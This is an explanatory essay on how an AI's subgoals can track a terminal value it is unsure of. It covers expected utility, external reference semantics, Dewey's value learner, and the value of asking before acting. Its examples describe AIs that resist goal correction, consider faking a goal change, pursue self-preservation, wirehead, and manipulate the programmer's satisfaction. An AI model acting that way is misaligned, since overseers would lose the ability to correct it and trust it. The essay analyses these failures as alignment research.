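# Whether an AI's subgoals can track a terminal value it does not yet know

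## What does it mean for a subgoal to track a terminal value?

A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental subgoal is something it pursues only because it expects the subgoal to serve a terminal value. This old distinction from moral philosophy matters in artificial intelligence because the people who build an AI system can rarely say exactly what they finally want from it. The system therefore has to choose subgoals for an end it knows only roughly. Its true value is the terminal value it ought to serve, whether or not it knows what that is, and its current estimate is its best description of that value so far. Since at least 2001, researchers have asked whether such a system could choose subgoals that serve the true value and not merely the current estimate. They have proposed systems that treat the stated goal as a guess, ask or wait before acting, keep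 options open, or let people overrule them.

### Means and ends

One way to find a terminal value is to keep asking why something is good. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), someone thinks it good to help people in need because it is good that their needs be met, which is good because it brings them pleasure. Eventually the only answer left is that something just is good. If each thing gets its goodness from the next, the chain must end in something whose goodness comes from nothing else. People disagree about where the chain ends. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that a hedonist may end it with happiness, and a deontologist with acting in accordance with a moral law.

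Everything earlier in the chain is instrumental. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of a blogger who sets out to write an insightful post in order to get as many subscribers as possible. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on Read the Sequences, gives another. You put your car keys in your pocket so that you can drive to the supermarket and get chocolate. Then you hear on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there. You take the keys back out, because you only wanted them in your pocket to get the chocolate.

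### Utility, expected utility and reward

Decision theorists put numbers on this. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, higher for better ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. Being dry and unencumbered has utility 10, being dry but stuck with an umbrella has 5, and getting wet has 0. The walker can't choose an outcome directly, only an act, and the act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the act:

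EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o)

With a 0.6 chance of rain, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, because the walker ends up dry but carrying an umbrella whether or not it rains. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities 8, 4 and 2 instead. The ranking is unchanged, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, compared with 4 for taking it, so leaving it is now the better choice. An agent that knows which outcomes its owner prefers, but not by how much, may therefore choose badly.

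In reinforcement learning, a system learns from numerical scores called rewards. A reward function assigns one to each state the agent passes through. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste, in which case the vegetables themselves carry a high reward. Or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health, in which case the meal has a low reward but a high *value*, because value also counts the rewards she can expect later. In the paper's model, the reward function expresses terminal goals, and value is calculated from it.

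Actual goals are often messier than this model. They can be qualitative or vague, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* points out, and sometimes nobody has put them into words, so an observer has to infer them from what people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), calls expected utility the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality but lists four main challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk.

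### Where a subgoal gets its worth

An instrumental subgoal gets all its worth from what the agent calculates will follow from it. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length design proposal, gives an early worked example in which an agent can do A or not do A. Doing A scores 23.75 and not doing it scores 8.94, so A is worth the difference, 14.81. An event E has an 83% chance of leading to A, so E becomes a subgoal worth 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. Then the agent lowers the score of B, one of the goals that A serves. The score for doing A drops to 19, so A is now worth 10.06 and E is worth 8.35. E has lost about a third of its worth because B's score fell, even though E itself and its chance of leading to A are unchanged.

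Yudkowsky calls subgoals "cached intermediate states between decisions and supergoals", where "supergoal" is his word for a terminal goal. In computing, a cache stores results so they don't have to be worked out again. An agent with unlimited computing power would not need subgoals, because it could score every possible action by how well it served the final goal. Real agents do need them, and a subgoal works as long as achieving it still helps achieve the final goal. In the Read the Sequences essay's example, getting into the car usually helps you reach the supermarket, but you would not tear the door off with a steam shovel to get in. The stored judgement ("being in the car is good") no longer applies in that case, because getting in that way would not help you reach the supermarket.

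Philosophers have found a similar problem with the idea that reasons pass from ends to means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives an example from Ryan Millsap in which Kenny has reason to bake both a loaf and a cake for a display on Marie Antoinette. Baking a giant loaf is a way of baking a loaf, but it uses up all the flour, so he can't bake the cake or complete the display. Kenny would approve the giant loaf if he judged it only by the subgoal of baking a loaf, so he has to check it against the end, which is the display.

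*Utility Engineering* (2025) tested whether large language models value some states for what they lead to. It used 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states, two final states and given odds of moving from one to the other. In one scenario, the first starting state led to the good ending 70% of the time and the second only 20%. If a model values the starting states for what they lead to, its utilities for all four states should fit values calculated from rewards at the two endings. They fitted closely enough for the paper to conclude that language models value some outcomes instrumentally. The test covered only judgements about short invented scenarios, so it doesn't show how a system treats its subgoals over weeks of work or whether the endings it prefers are the right ones.

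### Wrong about means, wrong about ends

An agent can fail by being wrong about means or about ends. If it is wrong about means, its goal is fine but its plan does not achieve it. The encyclopedia's entry on *Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of someone who wants a gin and tonic and reaches for a bottle that contains petrol. An agent that is wrong about ends carries out its plan successfully but gets a bad result. The standard example is King Midas, whom Van Roy (2025) uses to introduce misspecified rewards in the lecture notes *Reward Learning*. Midas wishes that everything he touches would turn to gold. A genie grants the wish literally, and Midas loses his food, his water and his daughter.

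Ordinary learning can, at least in principle, correct the first kind of error. Yudkowsky describes a mind that wants a wet sponge and believes that setting a sponge on fire makes it wet. When it lights the sponge and the sponge burns, the failed prediction gives it reason to try water next time. He also imagines a planet whose politics centers on which side of the road to drive on. Both parties want fewer accidents, so they could settle the dispute by comparing accident counts.

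An error about ends creates no gap between what an agent predicts and what happens. An agent built to turn things into gold predicts gold and gets gold, so by its own measure it has succeeded. More skill makes the outcome worse, since a less skilled agent would have failed to turn Midas's daughter into gold. The agent might notice that the king is weeping, and might even understand why. But it will treat the weeping as a reason to change course only if it takes people's reactions as evidence about what its goal should have been, and learning better ways to make gold doesn't teach it to do that.

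Decision theory cannot supply the correction on its own either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the normative theory as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside what values are appropriate. An agent with the wrong utility function can therefore satisfy every requirement of the theory and still do the wrong thing.

Some philosophers would question whether an agent can be wrong about its ends. The entry on *Instrumental Rationality* describes a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that pressing a certain button will do it. On a desire-based theory of reasons he ought to press it, but on a value-based theory he ought not to, because what he has reason to pursue depends on what is actually worth pursuing. This dispute matters less for an AI that works on someone's behalf, because even a desire-based theorist can judge the AI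 by the desires of the person it works for.

Those desires are hard to read off from behaviour, though. Alice's choice of vegetables looks the same whether she loves them or is putting up with them. Marklund and colleagues point out that the right help differs: in the first case an assistant should cook vegetables more often, and in the second, if she likes ice cream, it should look for a healthier kind. An assistant that guesses wrong may cook superbly and never find out. (People mix up means and ends in their own heads too, which doesn't help.)

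### Weak and strong tracking

The requirement that subgoals follow the true value, rather than the agent's current opinion of it, has a weak version and a strong version.

A subgoal tracks a terminal value *weakly* if the agent revises the subgoal when its current estimate of that value changes. For example, changing one number in the terminal values lowers the worth of event E above from 12.29 to 8.35. Weak tracking follows more or less automatically for any agent that computes its subgoals from its terminal values, but not for one that acts from habit or from a stored list of things to pursue.

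Weak tracking is worth having, but an agent can meet the requirement while acting on a wrong estimate of the terminal value. An agent that is permanently certain of a wrong value meets it perfectly, because its estimate never changes and so its subgoals never need revising. An agent whose estimate does improve may still drop a mistaken subgoal too late, after it has achieved that subgoal and cannot undo the result.

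A subgoal tracks a terminal value *strongly* if, in addition, the agent already takes into account the chance that its current estimate is wrong when it chooses the subgoal. Suppose two agents have the same best guess about what their owner wants, but one is 90% sure of it and the other is 99.9% sure. They may choose different subgoals if their subgoals track strongly, but they choose the same ones if their subgoals track only weakly, since each agent then plans only for its best guess.

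People often do something like this with means. Yudkowsky discusses the traveller who always leaves for the airport 30 minutes early, even on days when the extra time looks wasted. The traveller does this partly because they can't foresee every problem, such as a twisted ankle in the terminal. They also do it because arriving half an hour early wastes only that time, whereas arriving half an hour late means losing the ticket and perhaps the whole point of the trip. Strong tracking extends this caution from means to ends, so the agent also allows for the possibility that it is pursuing the wrong goal.

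### An AI that manages land

To make the difference exact, suppose an AI manages land for an owner whose terminal value is either harvest or wildlife, but the AI does not know which. Its credence (degree of belief, from 0 to 1) is 0.9 for harvest and 0.1 for wildlife. It can clear the scrub for crops, put in a mixed planting, or restore the habitat. It can also ask the owner first, which costs 1 and reveals the answer, and then choose among those three.

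| Option | Worth if the owner values harvest (0.9) | Worth if the owner values wildlife (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the scrub | 10 | −100 |
| Mixed planting | 4 | 4 |
| Restore habitat | 0 | 8 |
| Ask the owner, then choose | best of the above, minus 1 | best of the above, minus 1 |

If an agent tracks the terminal value only weakly, it plans from its current estimate, which is that the owner cares about the harvest. Clearing the scrub is the best option in the harvest column, so the agent clears it. If it learns next month that the owner cares about wildlife, it will stop clearing at once, but the scrub will already be gone. An agent that tracks strongly has to consider both columns before it acts, and what it should do then depends on how it weighs them.

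Among other things, the table assumes that a 10 in the harvest column is worth as much as a 10 in the wildlife column. The preferences within each column don't determine how the two scales compare, so someone has to choose an exchange rate. The encyclopedia's entry on expected utility gives the example of two people, Alice and Bob, whose preferences provide no way to equate a 10 on her scale with a 10 on his. If every number in the wildlife column were divided by a hundred, an agent sure that the owner wants wildlife would still rank the first three options the same way, but an agent unsure what the owner wants might not, because the −100 would have shrunk to −1.

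The example also assumes that the owner knows what she values, answers truthfully, and gives the same answer however the AI phrases the question. And it assumes that the list is complete, but she might want the land kept just as her father left it, which neither column describes.

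## How can an agent treat its current goal as a guess about the true one?

An agent whose goals are correct by definition has a reason to stop people from changing them, even the people who wrote them. Yudkowsky shows why with an AI that has three supergoals, G1, G2 and G3, and a programmer who wants to delete G3. If the AI allows the deletion, it will work only for G1 and G2, but if it blocks the deletion, it will keep working for all three. The AI judges both futures by its current goals, which include G3, so it blocks the deletion.

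The programmer's reasons don't change this result. Even if G3 was a typing error and the AI believes the programmer who says so, nothing in G1, G2 or G3 gives it a reason to care about typing errors. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a comic dialogue in which a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI prepares to turn the universe into copies of him. When he protests that he meant something else by "love", the AI answers that revising its goals would greatly lower the chance of getting a universe full of copies.

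There are exceptions. An AI that wants to grow might learn that someone will destroy it unless it changes its goals, and then changing them could be the better choice even by its present goals. (Pretending to change them would be better still, as Yudkowsky notes, if the AI could get away with it.)

### Does a rational agent have to keep its goals?

According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued from microeconomic theory in 2008 that any efficient goal-directed system will have certain subgoals, whatever its main goal is, even if nobody programs them in. Survival is useful for almost any objective because a system that has been destroyed can no longer pursue it. Keeping the same goals is also useful because, as *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) points out, future versions of an agent are more likely to achieve its current goal if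 they still pursue it.

More intelligence would not solve the problem. The review also describes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that essentially any level of intelligence can be combined with any type of goal. A very intelligent system built to compute the decimals of pi might never conclude that this is a waste of its time.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to an end) from ends-rationality (choosing ends for good reasons). Omohundro's argument relies only on means-rationality, but they argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

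Suppose that on Monday the AI that manages land has the goal of sowing the north field on Tuesday. On Monday night it deletes the goal, and on Tuesday it leaves the field bare. It did nothing irrational on Tuesday, because by then it no longer had the goal. On Monday it was not yet time to sow. So it is hard to say when the AI failed to take the means to an end it had.

On the "wide-scope" reading of means-end rationality, an agent can comply by dropping its goal. The requirement only forbids having an end, believing that some means is necessary for it, and not intending the means, all at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists three ways to escape this combination: intend the means, drop the end, or give up the belief. An AI that gives up on growing a crop therefore complies just as well as one that sows the field. The supplement also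 reports the objection that the three ways out do not seem equally rational. Someone who stops believing that fields need seed, merely to escape the conflict, seems to reason worse than someone who buys seed or gives up on the field.

An obvious objection to the timing argument is that the AI was irrational on Monday night. It still had the goal of a sown field then, and it needed to keep that goal as much as it needed to keep the seed. Everyone would agree that selling all the seed that night would have gone against its goal. Southan and colleagues accept that throwing away a needed means is normally irrational, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because the failure then comes only after the agent no longer has the goal.

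This exception is hard to defend. Means-rationality concerns whether an agent takes the means to its ends, not whether it achieves them. Suppose an AI that wants its field sown sells its seed on Monday, then finds on Tuesday that a neighbour has sown the field by mistake. The AI has not failed, but selling the seed was still irrational.

Behind the dispute lies a choice about how an agent scores the future, and it helps to write the two options down. Let s_t be the state of the world at time t, V_0 the value function the agent has now, and V_t the one it will have at time t. An agent can add up either of these:

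Σ_t V_0(s_t)  or  Σ_t V_t(s_t)

Suppose the fields yield 10 tonnes a year for three years, and V_0 counts tonnes. An agent that uses the first sum scores keeping its goal at 30 and adopting the goal of leaving the fields alone at 0, since idle fields yield nothing. It will keep its goal, just as the AI kept G3. An agent that uses the second sum scores each year by whatever goal it has that year. If the new goal awards 100 points for each year of idleness, adopting it scores 300. This agent will give up its harvest goal, but it will also rush to adopt whichever goal is easiest to satisfy, which would make it a bad farm manager. Agents that consider only the present step have no reason to protect their goals, but they can't plan a harvest either.

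The timing argument is also modest, since it is meant to show only that abandoning a goal is not irrational, not that agents will do so. For AI designers, its main lesson is that goal preservation depends on how the agent evaluates the future. Most useful planners evaluate the future by their present goals, so the calculation with G1, G2 and G3 still holds for them. To change the result, a designer has to change what the present goal refers to.

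### Three ways to aim at something

Agents don't defend their subgoals in this way. An AI that pursues subgoal S1 only for the sake of G1 will drop S1 once it learns that S1 doesn't lead to G1, as with the car keys and the chocolate. Even before it has such evidence, the AI can see that it should drop S1 if the evidence appears, because the evidence is likely to appear only if S1 really is useless. Protecting S1 from the evidence would make the AI less likely to achieve G1.

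Yudkowsky proposes to treat supergoals the same way. The AI would regard G1, G2 and G3 as its best guesses about what he calls Friendliness, which corresponds to the true value. A programmer's request to delete G3 would then be evidence that G3 was a bad guess. The AI loses nothing by dropping a bad guess, just as it loses nothing by dropping a useless S1. He calls this structure external reference semantics.

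The structure depends on how the AI would complete the sentence "I am trying to achieve...". He considers three endings:

1. the content of concept G0025 (the label under which the AI happens to store its idea of Friendliness);
2. "fulfil requests, don't violate people's wishes" and so on, a fixed description;
3. an outside thing, to which that description is an approximation.

The first ending allows a kind of self-deception. If the AI replaces the content of G0025 with something easy, such as "the number 7 exists", it can still truthfully report that it is achieving the content of G0025. It then has the indicator of success and no longer needs to succeed, which Yudkowsky calls wireheading, after the idea of wiring an electrode to the brain's pleasure centre.

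With the second ending, the trick no longer works, because the AI compares possible futures with the description itself, and a future in which it pursues the number 7 doesn't fit "fulfil requests". But a future in which programmers have corrected the description doesn't fit the old description either, so the AI resists the correction, like the AI with G1, G2 and G3.

The third ending is meant to avoid both failures. Rewriting the description would not change the outside thing, so the AI gains nothing by fooling itself. Yudkowsky compares this with the colour of the sky. An AI that can edit its own concepts can change its concept of the sky from blue to green, but if it understands that the concept refers to something, it won't expect the sky to turn green. And since the description is only an approximation, someone who knows more about the outside thing can improve it. *Superintelligence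 21*, a post for a reading group on Bostrom's book, gives an everyday comparison. Someone who wants to help a friend but doesn't know what she needs can still aim at it by following their best guess and trying to find out more.

Yudkowsky argues that an AI can think about Friendliness itself, even though it will only find another thought whenever it looks up what "Friendliness" refers to. The same is true of its thoughts about the sky, and nobody needs to put the sky inside the AI for it to think about the sky. The AI only has to handle the thing and its description by different rules. For example, it can revise the description when evidence comes in, but it can't improve the thing by editing the description.

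In practice the AI still has to judge a plan by its current description of the goal, because it has nothing else to judge by. It then discounts the result for the chance that the description is wrong. If a future has a 90% chance of fitting the description, and the description has a 90% chance of being correct, the future has a 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 chance of being what the AI is really after. This 81% is better read as a minimum, because a future could satisfy the true value even if the description were wrong.

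The discount often doesn't change which option the AI prefers, because it cancels out whenever it applies equally to every option. If a second future has an 80% chance of fitting the same description, its score falls to 0.72, and the first future still scores higher. The discount doesn't cancel out when one option would cut the AI off from further evidence about Friendliness, because the AI would then lose its chance to find the part of the description it has got wrong. Keeping access to that evidence is one of several subgoals that uncertainty about the goal can produce. The discount also doesn't cancel out when some options do far more damage than others if the description is wrong, as clearing the scrub did for the owner who cared about wildlife.

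### What approval and silence tell it

The AI also needs a way to learn about the outside thing. In Yudkowsky's simplest design it learns from programmers, whom it believes to know something about Friendliness. Suppose the AI thinks that some action X is Friendly with a probability of 90%. It also has beliefs about how the programmers will react. If X is Friendly, they will say so 80% of the time, will almost never call it unFriendly, and will otherwise say nothing. If X is unFriendly, they will object 90% of the time, approve by mistake 1% of the time, and say nothing 9% of the time. In 100,000 imaginary worlds, this gives:

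| | Programmers approve | Programmers object | Programmers say nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| X is Friendly (90,000 worlds) | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
| X is unFriendly (10,000 worlds) | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |

If the programmers approve, the AI must be in one of the 72,100 worlds in the first column of numbers. X is Friendly in 72,000 of them, so the AI's confidence that X is Friendly rises from 90% to 99.86%. If they object, that single remark raises the chance that X is *un*Friendly from 10% to 99.90%.

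Silence from the programmers also raises the AI's belief that X is Friendly, to 95.24%, because X is Friendly in 17,991 of the 18,891 worlds that remain. Yudkowsky calls this an unintended consequence of the fact that people are more likely to comment on bad things than on good ones. This inference could easily go wrong, because it assumes that the programmers have seen X and thought about it. If they have gone home for the night, their silence is no evidence either way, and the AI should stay at 90%. An AI that treated each hour of that silence as new, independent evidence would wrongly reach 99% after three hours.

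The 90% prior and the assumptions about how programmers react make up the AI's learning rule. An AI with a different rule would draw different conclusions from the same words.

### Dewey's value learner

Ten years later Daniel Dewey gave a general mathematical version. *Value learning*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, describes the proposal he made in *Learning What to Value* (2011). He argued against relying on simple reinforcement learning, because a system that maximizes specific rewards can end up far from what those rewards were supposed to stand for. His agent has a probability distribution over all possible utility functions. In slightly simplified notation, it chooses the action a that makes this sum largest:

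Σ_h P(h | past, a) · Σ_U P(U | h) · U(h)

Here h is a complete history, meaning everything the agent will have observed and done by the end of its run. P(h | past, a) is the probability of that history, given what has happened so far and the action the agent is considering. U is one candidate utility function, and U(h) is the score it gives h. P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right utility function, given h. The inner sum averages the candidates' scores for one history, and the outer sum averages the results over the histories that might follow from the action.

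The most important detail is the h in P(U | h), which means that the agent judges each future by what it would believe about its values *in that future*, after all the evidence has come in. *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates Dewey's rule with a drone that brings you a sandwich, either at work or at home. Suppose the drone thinks there is a 0.6 chance that you are at work. A sandwich is worth 1 in the right place and nothing in the wrong one, so flying straight to your workplace has an expected value of 0.6. If the drone first waits for a message telling it where you are, the sandwich cools and is worth only 0.9, but the drone is certain to deliver it to the right place, so waiting has an expected value of 0.9.

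If the drone scored the future using only its present probabilities, it would still give a weight of 0.6 to delivering at work, even in a future where it foresees a message reading "I'm at home". The best it could expect after waiting would be 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so it wouldn't wait. An agent can see a use in clarifying its values only if it expects them to become clearer.

(Where you are is an ordinary fact, so a real drone could simply want to deliver the sandwich to you, and be unsure about your location. The same arithmetic applies when the agent is unsure about what you want.)

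No computer could evaluate the formula, because it would have to add up every possible history and every possible utility function. The formula also doesn't tell a designer how to choose P(U | h), which is the hardest part. The designer has to decide what evidence counts for or against a candidate value, and by how much. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares discusses open problems in learning values from labelled examples, and raises questions about building systems that model their operators' preferences and act on them.

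Someone also has to decide what the candidates are guesses about. In the land example, they were guesses about what the owner values. For an AI that acts for everyone, one proposal is coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought better, to the extent that those wishes agree. *Value learning* lists it with coherent aggregated volition and coherent blended volition, and dates most such proposals between 2004 and 2010. Nobody can look up an extrapolated volition, but an external goal requires only that there is some fact about it and that people's words and choices are evidence of that fact. Critics can doubt both conditions, since people might never agree however much they learned, and the result might depend on the order in which they learned it.

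### Probabilities or just weights?

Yudkowsky warned that a system can attach numbers called "probabilities" to its goals and still lack external reference. For example, an AI might have several supergoals, each with its own strength, and certain events might raise or lower those strengths. Its mathematics could be exactly the same as that of an AI with probabilistic supergoals, but calling the strengths probabilities wouldn't make them beliefs about anything.

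Dewey's formula shows how serious the warning is. If P(U | h) were the same for every history, the inner sum would be a fixed weighted average of the candidate utility functions, which is itself a utility function. An agent with a 0.9 weight on harvest and a 0.1 weight on wildlife would then have a definite goal that blends the two, and as much reason to defend it as the AI had to defend G3. Letting the weights depend on the history allows the agent to learn. But the inner sum still gives each history one definite score, so the agent still has a fixed higher-level goal, which is to do well by whatever values its learning rule would pick out. It will accept new evidence about its values, but it may not let a programmer replace the learning rule, because it will judge the replacement by the old rule.

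We can partly test whether the numbers behave like beliefs by checking that the AI's current belief equals the average of the beliefs it expects to have after seeing the evidence. A rational agent can't expect evidence to move its belief in a particular direction, because if it could, it should have moved already. The numbers from 2001 meet this condition. The AI starts with a 90% belief that X is Friendly. It expects approval with a probability of 72.1%, which would move that belief to 99.86%, an objection with 9.0%, which would move it to 0.10%, and silence with 18.9%, which would move it to 95.24%. Weighted by their probabilities, these beliefs average 90%. Weights that aren't beliefs need not meet this condition. For example, a designer could make every press of a green button add 0.2 to the strength of G1, and an agent that expected a press would also expect G1 to get stronger.

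Passing the test is not enough, because an agent can update consistently on badly mistaken assumptions about what the evidence means, as the AI that counted silent hours did.

### When the signal becomes the goal

If the weights are only weights, Yudkowsky expects the supergoals to turn into stand-ins for whatever signal adjusts them. That signal is then correct by definition, and the system fails as it did before. In the next part of his dialogue, the programmer has tried to repair the AI that wanted to fill the universe with copies of him. The AI now concludes that its real supergoal is to maximize the programmer's satisfaction with its goal system, so it offers to rewire his brain for maximum satisfaction. The programmer objects that the things he is satisfied *with* are what matter. The AI agrees that he is dissatisfied now but replies that the rewiring will soon change that.

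The programmer's satisfaction was useful evidence about the true goal as long as the AI didn't interfere with it. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) works out when agents that learn their values have a motive to influence what they learn.

Another of Yudkowsky's examples suggests how to tell a goal outside the agent from one that has been reduced to a signal. He imagines an AI that controls traffic and serves something called "Travelness". Its programmers have told it, one vehicle at a time, that each of thousands of vehicles should go to its destination at 40 miles per hour. Then vehicle 4,145 appears, which the programmers haven't mentioned yet. If Travelness is something outside the AI with some order to it, the AI will expect that this vehicle should go at 40 too. If a programmer then types 39 but gives that figure a confidence of only 0.001%, the AI will still think 40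 more likely.

If Travelness is only what the programmers type, it has no content for vehicle 4,145 until they type something. There is nothing yet to be right or wrong about, so the programmers can't make a mistake. An AI with this goal might still predict what they will type and move the car in advance. But an AI treats the programmers' words as evidence of something else only if it can suspect them of a mistake.

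The ability to make such guesses also carries a risk. If the AI assigns a 10% probability to Travelness being the same today as tomorrow, and a 10% probability to the programmers saying "40" tomorrow, together these give it a 1% reason to move the vehicle now. With no reason against moving it, the AI will do so. Yudkowsky suggests that a more developed AI might have rules against acting on such weak reasoning until a programmer confirms it.

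### Trusting the teacher

The AI learns about Friendliness from its programmers because it believes they know about it, but it believes that because they told it so. Yudkowsky admits that this is circular but argues that the circle need not be vicious. If the programmers say their statements are reliable, and they are, the AI is right to believe them. The AI can also check their reliability by comparing their stated confidence with how often they are right. If they claim 95% confidence in each of 100 statements and 95 turn out to be true, their claims were accurate. If they claim 99% and only 95 turn out to be true, the AI will learn to read "99%" as "95%", so programmers gain nothing by exaggerating.

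This circularity limits how much the AI can trust its programmers. Both honest and dishonest programmers will tell the AI that they are trustworthy, so the claim gives it no reason to change its mind. Suppose the AI reads about human nature on the internet and decides there is at least a 0.2% chance that self-serving bias has made the programmers overconfident about everything, including their own reliability. Yudkowsky concludes that the AI will then never put more than 99.8% confidence in anything they tell it, unless it finds some other reason to trust them. Hiding the programmers' claims in the source code would not help for long, since a capable AI would eventually realize that the programmers wrote it.

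An AI learns less from its programmers' feedback when it doubts their judgment. In the earlier table, approval raised the AI's confidence from 90% to 99.86%. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 10% chance that the programmers approve of harmful actions just as readily as Friendly ones, and that such programmers would approve as often overall as reliable ones. The same approval then raises its confidence only to about 98.9%.

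The checking also works better for facts than for values. When a programmer says a bridge can carry ten tonnes, the AI can check by watching the bridge. When she says wildlife matters more than harvest, the AI may have nothing to check her claim against except further statements by her or other people. The AI could assume that someone who is reliable about bridges is also reliable about values, but that assumption would be part of its learning rule, which it probably also got from her.

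An honest mistake by the programmers does limited damage, because they may still have taught the AI sound methods for detecting errors, which it can use to find the mistake. A deliberate lie is worse, because someone who lies about the answer may also have lied about how to check it. If the AI catches its programmers telling further lies to protect the first one, on a matter basic to its goals, it has reason to doubt nearly everything they taught it, including that they could be trusted. Yudkowsky thinks the outcome then depends on whether the AI has learned anything about its goals independently of the programmers. An AI that learned everything from one team would not have.

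## Which subgoals follow from uncertainty about the terminal value?

An agent that treats its goal as a guess needs some subgoals that an agent with a fixed goal would not need. It may have to ask a question, wait for someone else to act first, or choose a plan that does little harm if the guess is wrong. These subgoals follow from the ordinary expected-utility calculation once the agent is unsure which utility function is right, so a designer doesn't have to program them in one by one.

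### Three ways to manage the land

The AI that manages land assigns a 90% probability to its owner valuing harvest and 10% to its owner valuing wildlife. Three agents with these probabilities could each act differently.

One agent acts on the most probable value, so it clears the scrub. Weighted by probability, clearing scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1 on average. Even restoring the habitat, which is best only for the value the agent thinks unlikely, would have averaged 0.8.

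Another agent averages over both values but never considers learning more. It scores clearing at −1, restoring at 0.8 and the mixed planting at 4, so it plants the mixture. The mixture is the only option that does tolerably well in both columns, though it isn't the best in either.

The last agent can ask the owner first. If she says "harvest", it clears the scrub and gets 10 − 1 = 9. If she says "wildlife", it restores the habitat and gets 8 − 1 = 7. Asking is therefore worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 7 = 8.8, more than twice as much as the mixture.

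The AI should ask before clearing the scrub unless it is more than about 99.1% sure that the owner values harvest. Let p be its credence in harvest. Asking has an expected value of 9p + 7(1 − p), or 2p + 7, and clearing without asking has an expected value of 10p − 100(1 − p), or 110p − 100. These are equal when p = 107/108. Asking lowers the payoff by 1 whatever the owner values, but if the owner values wildlife, the answer raises the payoff from −100 to 8 before that 1 is subtracted, a gain of 108. Asking is therefore better as long as the chance of wildlife is above 1 in 108. An AI that is 90% sure of harvest should ask, and one that is 99.9% sure should clear the scrub.

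An AI that leans towards wildlife should stop asking at a quite different threshold, once it is 90% sure, because if it restores the habitat by mistake, the owner loses only a harvest worth 10. The two decisions therefore require different levels of confidence.

Asking can be worthwhile even if the owner sometimes gives the wrong answer. If she is right 90% of the time, whichever value she holds, asking has a net value of 6.82, still well above the 4 from planting the mixture. If she is right only 70% of the time, the net value of asking is 3.66, so the AI should plant the mixture without asking.

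### What information is worth

The value of information is the expected utility of learning something and then choosing, minus the expected utility of choosing now. If the AI could get the owner's answer without losing any utility, its expected utility would be 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 = 9.8. Without the answer, its expected utility is at most 4. The answer is worth the difference, 5.8, so the AI should be willing to give up as much as 5.8 in utility to get it.

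M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, write the same idea for an assistant that can ask its user a question a:

V(a | h) = E_o [ max_y E[U(y) | h, a, o] ] − max_y E[U(y) | h]

Here h is the conversation so far, o is the user's answer, y is a possible result, and U(y) is what y is worth to the user. In the first term, the assistant picks the best y after hearing the answer, so it can pick a different y for each answer. In the second, it has to pick one y before hearing the answer.

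This difference can't be negative. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility, because the agent can always ignore what it hears and do what it would have done anyway. It gains if some answer would lead it to a better choice. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) traces the result to work by Ronald Howard a year earlier.

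Nguyen-Hien and colleagues give a geometrical version. Each action's expected utility is a straight line when plotted against the agent's credence p. The agent always takes the action whose line is highest at its present credence, so its best expected utility follows the upper edge of the lines, which can only bend upwards. In the land example, the edge is at 8 when p is 0, at 4 when p is 0.9 and at 10 when p is 1. An answer moves p from 0.9 to either 0 or 1, and the average height of the edge at those two points, weighted by their probabilities, is 9.8, compared with 4 at the agent's present credence.

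The result depends on several assumptions:

- The information is free. The land AI pays 1 for its answer, which is why it should sometimes not ask.
- The agent has the same actions available afterwards, and each is worth as much as before. If the sowing season ends while the owner thinks it over, this fails.
- The agent updates its beliefs consistently and acts on them.

It also concerns only the outcome the agent should expect given its own probabilities, so free information can still make a particular outcome worse. With the owner who answers correctly 90% of the time, there is a 1% chance that she values wildlife but says "harvest" by mistake, and the AI then clears her scrub. If it hadn't asked, it would have planted the mixture.

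### Where "find out more" gets its worth

In the land table, asking is the best choice when the AI does not know what the owner values, even though it is second best in both columns. If she values harvest, asking first scores 9 and clearing straight away scores 10. If she values wildlife, asking scores 7 and restoring scores 8.

This helps explain Yudkowsky's 2001 claim that a subgoal such as "resolve this ambiguity in my goals" cannot draw its worth from any of the AI's current descriptions of Friendliness, his name for the true value. An AI that judged the question by either description, "harvest" or "wildlife", would see a loss of 1 point. The question is worth asking because the AI expects to serve the real Friendliness better afterwards, whatever that turns out to be. Yudkowsky suggested thinking of such subgoals, metaphorically, as children of the part of the supergoal that the AI doesn't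 yet know.

That raises a puzzle about how an AI can calculate with something it doesn't know. Yudkowsky describes two ways.

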